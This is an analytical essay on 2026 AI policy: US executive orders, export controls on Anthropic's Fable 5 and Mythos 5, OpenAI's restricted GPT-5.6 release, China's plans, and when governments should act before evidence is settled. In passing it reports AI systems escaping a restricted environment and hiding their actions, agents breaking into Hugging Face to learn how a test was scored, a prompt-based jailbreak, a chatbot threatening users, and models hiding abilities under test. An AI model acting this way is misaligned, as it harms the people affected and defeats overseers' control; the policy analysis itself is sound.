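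Observers disagreed about who had won. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats the cut from 90 days to 30 as a sign of the technology executives' power. It adds that the order changed little because the main developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. A LessWrong post, *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, calls the order a fairly major win for officials who worry about safety, because the text barely differed from the draft that Trump had rejected as too restrictive.

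The shock view explains the timing of the order well, if the announcement of Mythos counts as a shock. The announcement was sudden and suggested worse harm to come, but like the ozone hole it had no immediate victims. It also reported an expert finding, so supporters of the experts' view can cite it too. Their case is weaker because the finding came from one company and specialists disagreed about how much it meant.

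Substitutes also played a part. Anthropic and OpenAI were already limiting their strongest cyber models to trusted partners before the order, which gave the administration a working example to copy. Pielke would expect the remedy to come before the policy, as it did here.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and, for the public, a version with safeguards called Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, used a series of prompts to make Fable give restricted information about cyberattacks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about this on 11 June. Nobody has established whether the government had asked Amazon to run the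 tests.

The next afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disputed the evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and said that other public models could find them without any trick. If so, Amazon had found a weakness in Fable's safeguards but had not shown that Fable gave attackers an ability they lacked. An administration official told Axios that rival models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos.

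The two sides also disagree about what happened between the warning and the letter. Sacks said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A person familiar with Anthropic said that officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously mentioned a threat to national security. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the same technique, but Semafor could not find out why.

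Bad relations between Anthropic and the administration may have mattered as much as the technical finding. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response to the problem had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

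The legal basis was doubtful. American export rules let the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter's restrictions applied to nearly all foreigners. The department also had to treat use of the model as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology itself is released to that person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never receives the model itself. The department could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train an imitation. A customer sued on 23 June.

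The department let some American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that the department could reimpose the controls and that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic also added safeguards that send some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model.

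Officials made this decision on one company's warning, without prior expert agreement or a measured threshold. Anthropic disputed the warning's merits. Fable, a safer version of Mythos 5, was itself a substitute, but the government rejected it until Anthropic strengthened the safeguards.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, and the administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

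Officials invoked no law, and they may not have needed one because, as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and could expect the same. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. Some of the cooperation therefore began before the export controls, though OpenAI might have resisted the limits if the controls had not been imposed.

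The administration said it completed the voluntary framework on 1 August, the deadline in the June order, but it did not publish the text. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued on 1 September for information about the rules, their legal authority and the companies taking part (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, 2026).

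Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blames the improvisation on officials' earlier dismissal of the risks. Khan told Politico that, as a result, they had neither prepared nor hired the experts they needed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) also quotes an AI trade group asking for a formal process. Kingdon's work on policy windows suggests that such trouble is likely when a problem becomes urgent before officials have a detailed proposal ready.

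### Why cyberattacks came before loss of control

In its April documents about Mythos, Anthropic also warned about loss of control. Earlier versions of the model had escaped from a restricted environment, done more than users asked, and tried to hide what they had done. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, urged policymakers to pay more attention to this evidence than to misuse by hackers. The executive order nevertheless defines the models it covers entirely by their cyber ability.

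The needs of a regulator better explain why officials responded so differently to the two warnings. Anthropic's reputation and the date of the announcement cannot explain the difference, because both warnings concerned the same model and came from the same company in the same month.

| What an official needs | Cyberattacks with AI | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A harm within the mandate | Break-ins at banks, hospitals and government offices | A possible future harm that no major agency had as its main task |
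| A cause | A software flaw that engineers can confirm | Behaviour that developers may struggle to reproduce or explain |
| A party to regulate | Attackers, software owners and AI developers | AI developers, often before they release anything |
| A quantity to limit | Success on simulated attacks | No agreed measure |
| A remedy at bearable cost | Software repairs and restricted access | Better monitoring, or slower development |

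Officials at the Treasury, the NSA and the White House cyber office had worked on computer security for years, so they could see that a bank with unpatched software was in danger without accepting a new theory of how AI might behave. They could also imagine a familiar attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service.

Officials also had a simpler reason to put cyberattacks first. Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from the model's own misbehaviour as very low, though higher than for earlier models, and most of the severe incidents involved unreleased versions. An official who believed the company's assessments of both risks would have treated cyberattacks as more urgent even if the two had been equally easy to regulate.

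The priority also continued an existing policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift under Trump from AI safety, which includes making models follow human values, to AI security, which includes protecting systems from attack. Europe's code of practice shows that a government can include loss of control in its rules when independent experts write the first draft. But those experts had about ten months, while American officials were reacting to a model that already existed.

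### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how a cybersecurity test they were taking was scored. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents during the test.

The event fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the Mythos announcement does. It was sudden, had an identifiable victim and suggested that worse could follow. The agents had also broken into somebody else's computers, which made the loss of control an offence that officials already understood.

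The federal government has published no binding rule in response. It completed its framework soon after the break-in, but Trump had already set the deadline in June. The June order arranges for the government to have access to a model in the weeks before a company gives it to outside partners, but OpenAI had not released these agents to anyone. Officials may have extended the framework to models that companies use internally, but it is secret, so outsiders cannot check. By the end of the summer, members of Congress had introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress cited recent hacking by AI models as a reason for Congress to do more.

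California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit needs a defendant and a harm but not a general measure of risk, so a state can bring one before regulators agree on what to limit. If California wins, the judgment could give other developers a reason to improve their safeguards. Britain took more than three years to pass a national law in response to the London smog, so it is too early to call the break-in a failed shock.

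### China's plans

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

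An essay in a Party journal can prepare officials for a new policy, but it does not show who persuaded the leadership or what the rules will require. Chinese scientists may have convinced officials that the danger is real. The leadership may also want more control over companies at home, or a stronger position in the talks that Beijing and Washington were considering before a summit in May. If the new standards include limits on autonomous AI research or tests for loss of control, the experts' view will look stronger. If they mostly concern content and data, the essay probably had little influence on them.

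### Rivalry, lobbying and existing agencies

Rivalry with China figured in the American decisions, but officials used it to justify opposite policies. Trump cited it in May as a reason not to sign an order on testing. In June officials withdrew Fable because they worried that Chinese users would get hold of it. Rivalry also does not seem to fully explain the form the policies took. A government worried about China should prefer measures that keep models from foreigners to measures that slow its own companies. But the export controls, which began as a limit on foreigners, also cut off Americans, and the limits on GPT-5.6 directly delayed an American company.

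Lobbying explains the events of May better. The public evidence about Mythos hardly changed between the invitation to the signing and the signing's cancellation, but Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg called the president. This supports Adler's point that a small group with much at stake can defeat a policy that most people want. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79 per cent favoured government testing before release. Lobbying cannot explain why Trump signed a similar order 12 days later, unless the shorter review period satisfied the industry.

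Existing security agencies strongly influenced which risk the government addressed, and they competed for control. According to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), Bessent complained privately that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run model testing. The final order gave the Treasury a leading role in coordinating software repairs and let the NSA's director decide which models to cover. An agency that wins such a role has a reason to keep looking for the risks it was set up to handle.

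The government also wanted to use these models. Federal agencies sought access to Mythos after April. Three days after signing the June order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A 30-day preview helps officials check for dangers and gives them an early look at a valuable tool.

### How far such recent events can show causes

Much of what is known about the American decisions comes from anonymous sources who wanted the public to believe their side. The administration has called Anthropic reckless, and Anthropic has called the order of 12 June a misunderstanding. Historians of the ozone treaty still disagree about why Reagan approved strong controls, even though they had access to memos and diaries.

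The three episodes are also closely connected. The same few officials made all the federal decisions, and what they did to Anthropic may have affected how OpenAI behaved two weeks later. Counting the episodes as three independent tests of a theory would exaggerate the evidence for or against it.

By May, GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British institute, yet officials paid less attention to who could use it. This suggests that cyber scores alone did not determine their response. But Mythos 5 did modestly better than the preview on cyber benchmarks, so officials may have had a technical reason to treat it differently from GPT-5.5 in June.

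If the government publishes the classified benchmark scores, researchers can check whether models with similar scores faced similar restrictions, which could settle part of the question. Documents from the Protect Democracy lawsuit might show whether officials had a threshold in mind before they restricted GPT-5.6 or chose one afterwards.

### The episodes against the five views

The table shows whether each view would have led an observer to expect the outcome. These judgements were made with the outcome already known, which tends to make every view look better than it is. "Partly" means that a view explains one important feature of the decision but not another.

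| Episode | Expert agreement | Costs and benefits | Countability | Shock | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Yes: experts agreed on disclosure | Yes: the cheaper approach passed | Yes: compute threshold | No: no comparable event | Yes: companies already published safety frameworks |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Partly: experts wrote the code, not the law | Yes: most of the cost falls on foreign developers | Yes: compute threshold | Unclear | Partly: the code built on companies' practices |
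| Executive Order 14409 | Partly: testers saw a real advance but disputed its size | Partly: fits a mild order, not the reversal in May | Partly: cyber tests existed, but the official benchmark came later | Yes, if Mythos counts as a shock | Yes: companies already restricted access |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No: the finding was in dispute | Unclear: no published estimate | No: officials named two models without a threshold | Partly: Amazon's warning came the day before | Partly: Fable returned with stronger safeguards |
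| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No: no published assessment | Unclear: no published estimate | No: the framework was unfinished | Partly: Mythos had already alarmed officials | Yes: a limited release was available |
| Response to the Hugging Face break-in | Unclear | Unclear | Yes: no agreed unit, and no published federal rule | Partly: a lawsuit, but no new rule yet | Yes: no cheap alternative to slower development |
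| China's plans | Unclear: influence of scientists unknown | Unclear | Unclear: standards not yet written | Unclear | Unclear |

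## Whether governments should act on AI before the evidence is settled

The US Commerce Department acted on disputed evidence when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. Less than two years earlier, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on AI disasters, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. Both had to decide before the evidence was settled, and either decision may turn out to be a mistake.

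### The evidence dilemma

The United Nations panel, in describing the evidence dilemma, stresses that clear evidence may arrive too late to use. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues also warn that a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures. Once companies have hired compliance staff and an agency has built its budget around a rule, both have reasons to defend it, even if it achieves little.

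The UN panel points out that government experts mainly see the test data that AI companies choose to share, whereas medicines and aircraft go through independent assessment. It suggests more realistic tests, better tools for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Monitoring after release has limits, though. Developers cannot see how people use downloaded models, and incidents can happen before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

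### The case for evidence before burdens

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies to deal with it. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and a larger group added that policy should speed up the production of evidence.

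Supporters of this approach often ask about marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with a search engine or ordinary software. If a model provides a dangerous recipe that is available in any university library, a rule requiring it to refuse will inconvenience chemists and protect almost nobody. But a model that can also correct a novice's mistakes does add risk, and researchers can try to measure how much before officials restrict anything.

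A wrong rule can also make people less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to develop like earlier technologies. For example, a government that let only two or three companies build powerful models would concentrate wealth and power in them, and a flaw in one of their models could affect everybody.

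In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when dangerous models are easy to get. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup within an hour is safer from hackers whether or not they use AI, so its managers don't need to wait for experts to agree about AI risk before setting one up.

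Kapoor and colleagues also want governments to reform institutions. For instance, AI may help chemists find drugs faster, but patients will not benefit much if clinical trials still take years, so officials should ask how to test drugs more efficiently. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

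Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and repair. Backups would not help against an engineered virus that spread before anyone noticed it. Building vaccine factories and fixing the software of thousands of small water companies would also take years and cost a lot. A government that wants to be resilient in time therefore has to spend before the evidence is settled, though it may regret that spending less than it would regret a bad restriction.

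### The case against waiting for proof

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the available evidence is biased, and that governments that insist on a high standard of proof will therefore systematically neglect some risks.

Evidence about AI's risks is incomplete partly because companies disclose selectively. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also learn more about harms they can easily test in a laboratory than about gradual effects on society. A good safety record may also reveal little about rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986.

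Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of some calls for evidence. They object that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company affiliations that it did not list, and compare recent statements about AI with those of people who manufactured doubt about tobacco and climate change. This is a reason to check the sceptics' claims carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong, because an honest person who saw little evidence of danger would say much the same thing.

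Irreversible harm is a better reason not to wait. A government can learn from ordinary accidents and compensate the victims, but it may be unable to recover from a deadly engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). No science could give that guarantee for any powerful technology, so his statement alone does not justify a particular rule.

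Some developers accept part of this argument. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind concede that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but they reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe. They work on some risks now and defer others until they know more about the AI abilities involved. They expect to foresee the deferred risks in time, provided safety research speeds up along with AI development.

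Evidence can also change in less time than many laws take to pass. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047 in a letter, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Less than a year later, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company had not proved that the model was dangerous, but it could not rule out that the model would significantly help novices obtain weapons of mass destruction.

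### Rules that produce evidence

Both sides can support rules that require companies to produce information. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Officials who know little about an ingredient may have good reason to postpone a ban, but they also have good reason to require the label.

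Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for such rules. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders do the same, report serious incidents and document how they could shut a system down. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen goals, while Britain and the United States each fully met only one. California and New York have since made some of these practices compulsory.

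Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) gave Newsom similar advice after his veto, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report's three leaders and two lead writers also signed the *Science* article, so the people who ask for better evidence overlap with those who propose laws to produce it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues count simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm, and point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode.

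Bommasani and colleagues draw two of their lessons from tobacco and energy: governments should require disclosure early, and somebody independent should check what companies disclose. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. Weak federal law also overrode tougher state measures. Much of what the companies knew came out through lawsuits, and in 1998 they agreed to a settlement that would cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

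The energy case concerns predictions of harm. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the engineer John Laurmann warned a task force at the institute that climate change could halt world economic growth. Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the danger. Bommasani and colleagues think that independent reviewers could have given governments a fuller picture. They also cite the Stern Review, a 2006 British government study that put the cost of unchecked climate change at 5 to 20 per cent of world income a year, against about 1 per cent for cutting emissions. Nordhaus and other economists objected that the estimate depended on an unusually low discount rate.

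Disclosure of tobacco and oil companies' internal research might have changed less than the California Report implies. Independent scientists had published strong evidence that smoking was harmful by the mid-1950s, and academic climate projections agreed with the oil companies' own. Governments could have acted on that published research. Disclosure should matter more for AI, because outsiders cannot repeat a company's experiments on a model they have no access to.

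Critics of process rules worry that they will burden developers and that the reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter laws would follow only if the information persuaded legislators. A more serious danger is that governments will collect reports instead of acting. Governments agreed to limit CFCs within two years of promising research in the Vienna Convention, but the climate convention of 1992 has produced far more reporting than cuts in emissions.

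### False alarms and missed warnings

Advocates of earlier action have to consider how often early warnings are wrong. Most of the case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) describe warnings that governments neglected. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not complete its ban on asbestos until 1999. The first volume cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, rather than 1993, would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and €19 billion in costs.

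The editors mostly chose hazards that had turned out to be harmful, then looked back for early warnings, so these cases cannot show how often such warnings are right. The editors also looked for false alarms. For the first volume, they considered an American list of about 25 and invited the people who had recommended it to write up the strongest half-dozen, but nobody accepted.

For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms. They confirmed only four, in which governments had acted against a danger that later evidence did not support. They found that in most of the others the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no government had regulated the supposed hazard.

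The four confirmed cases concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease and a swine flu outbreak. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a flu pandemic that did not occur. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people, for every 100,000 doses.

The error rate of precautionary rules cannot be calculated from the four out of 88, because researchers would need a complete list of such rules, including those nobody had complained about. The count also depends on how false alarms are defined, because a rule against a hazard that scientists still dispute does not count as one. The count does show that many popular examples of false alarms are poor ones. Critics of precaution add that its harms can be hard to see. Sunstein, for example, has argued that precautions create risks of their own. If a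 rule keeps a useful medicine off the market, nobody can name the patients the medicine would have saved.

### When waiting pays

The right choice depends on the circumstances, as a calculation can show. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a suspected hazard is real. If it is, it does $40 billion of damage each year without a rule. A rule would prevent all the damage, but companies would have to spend $12 billion on equipment, and they could not recover that money if the government later repealed the rule.

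Acting now costs $12 billion. If the government waits a year for clear evidence, the expected damage is 10 per cent of $40 billion. There is also a 10 per cent chance that it will then need the rule:

(0.1 × 40) + (0.1 × 12) = $5.2 billion

Waiting is cheaper, but if clear evidence takes five years to arrive, the expected cost of waiting rises to $21.2 billion and the government should act now.

Irreversible damage changes whether governments should act before the evidence is settled, even when officials learn quickly. Suppose clear evidence arrives after one year, but nobody can repair the damage done in that year, so it costs $400 billion in total instead of $40 billion.

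| Situation | Cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of a real hazard is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence in one year | $12 billion | $5.2 billion | 23 per cent |
| Clear evidence in five years | $12 billion | $21.2 billion | 6 per cent |
| Clear evidence in one year, but irreversible damage | $12 billion | $41.2 billion | 3 per cent |

The calculation also shows when it makes sense to start with a rule that produces evidence. If a reporting requirement cost $1 billion and cut the wait for evidence from five years to one, the expected cost would be $6.2 billion, about half the cost of acting now. Reporting would not be enough in the irreversible case, because most of the expected loss comes from the first year.

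The case for waiting is stronger when the rule costs more. If the rule also delayed useful products, bringing its total cost to $60 billion, waiting would be cheaper in all three situations.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. Officials may not need a precise estimate, since they only have to judge whether the chance is above or below the figure in the last column. But experts' estimates for the worst AI risks differ so much that some are above such figures and others below.

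Better estimates of the damage would help too. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would still be guessing, but officials could see their assumptions and challenge them.

### Rules designed to change

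Acting early is less risky if officials can easily revise the rule. The Montreal Protocol requires expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. Governments can then adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers.

A government's proposed adjustment must reach the others six months before the meeting. If consensus fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, and the same rule applies to changes to ozone-depletion potentials. Under the current rules, that majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them, six months after formal notification, and no parliament has to ratify the change.

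To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In London in June 1990, governments adopted both an adjustment and an amendment. The adjustment, which set earlier deadlines for the original CFCs and halons, took effect in March 1991, but the amendment that added other chemicals did not take effect until August 1992. The parties can also exempt essential uses, as they did for asthma inhalers, so they could set strict deadlines without solving every problem first.

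AI companies have tried to make their commitments flexible by linking them to what a model can do. Typically, a company must put specified safeguards in place before releasing a model if tests show that it has a specified dangerous ability. People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can still agree to this kind of commitment, because those who think the threshold is decades away expect it to require very little until then. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of these frameworks were voluntary.

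Anthropic applied its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 under a commitment of this kind. Google also set an early-warning level below its threshold for dangerous cyber ability. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the warning level and that a version released within months might reach the threshold.

| | Montreal Protocol adjustments | Companies' AI commitments |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a change | An expert review at least every four years | A test result |
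| Who judges the evidence | Independent panels, then governments | Usually the company |
| Who must comply | Every party to the treaty | The company that made the promise |
| Who can weaken the rule | The parties, by consensus or a large majority | Usually the company |

A company's commitment to act on test results can take effect within days, much faster than a treaty, but the company usually controls every step. The UN panel notes that developers define their own thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification. Whether a threshold has been crossed can depend on who decides, as when METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

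A legislature could combine the two designs by writing the thresholds into law, letting an independent body decide when a model has reached one, and requiring a yearly review even if no model has. The review would matter because a model that recognises a test might hide an ability that should have triggered the safeguards.

### Where the environmental comparison breaks down

The Protocol's panels could work to a four-year schedule because the ozone layer changes slowly. In one study cited by the UN panel, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a hundredfold in the four years between reviews.

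Assessors have responded by working faster. The next annual report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI should be ready for a meeting in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, which would give governments more time. That seems more likely for medicine or law than for cyberattacks, since a single attacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

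Strategic rivalry is a second difference. A country that kept making CFCs gained cheap refrigerants, whereas one that keeps developing AI may gain a military advantage. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and both joined the Montreal Protocol. Governments also share an interest in avoiding models that their own developers cannot control, so they may find it easier to negotiate about loss of control than about general capability. Rivalry is a much weaker reason to reject domestic reporting rules, because these rules do little to slow a country's companies.

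AI also brings larger private benefits than CFCs did. According to the UN panel, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and many of them would notice if a rule made it worse. Bommasani and colleagues reply with the example of seat belts, which protect people without limiting where a car can take them. As late as 1984, 65 per cent of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them. A filter that blocks help with weapons is like a seat belt if it doesn't affect other uses, but a limit on the pace of development is not, because it delays useful abilities along with dangerous ones.

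Finally, AI involves no single substance that governments could ban. American regulators face a similar problem with pesticides, which include many chemicals that farmers need. They examine studies of each product's toxicity. They can also approve a product conditionally, allow emergency uses and re-evaluate it later. AI regulators could likewise require developers to provide evidence about each model before release.

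However, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that pesticide rules work within a territory, while computing technology crosses borders. A regulator can order shops to stop selling a pesticide, but nobody can recall a model that people around the world have downloaded. Officials would have to examine such a model before its developer published it. If the model could do serious harm inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did, they would have to examine it before the company started using it.
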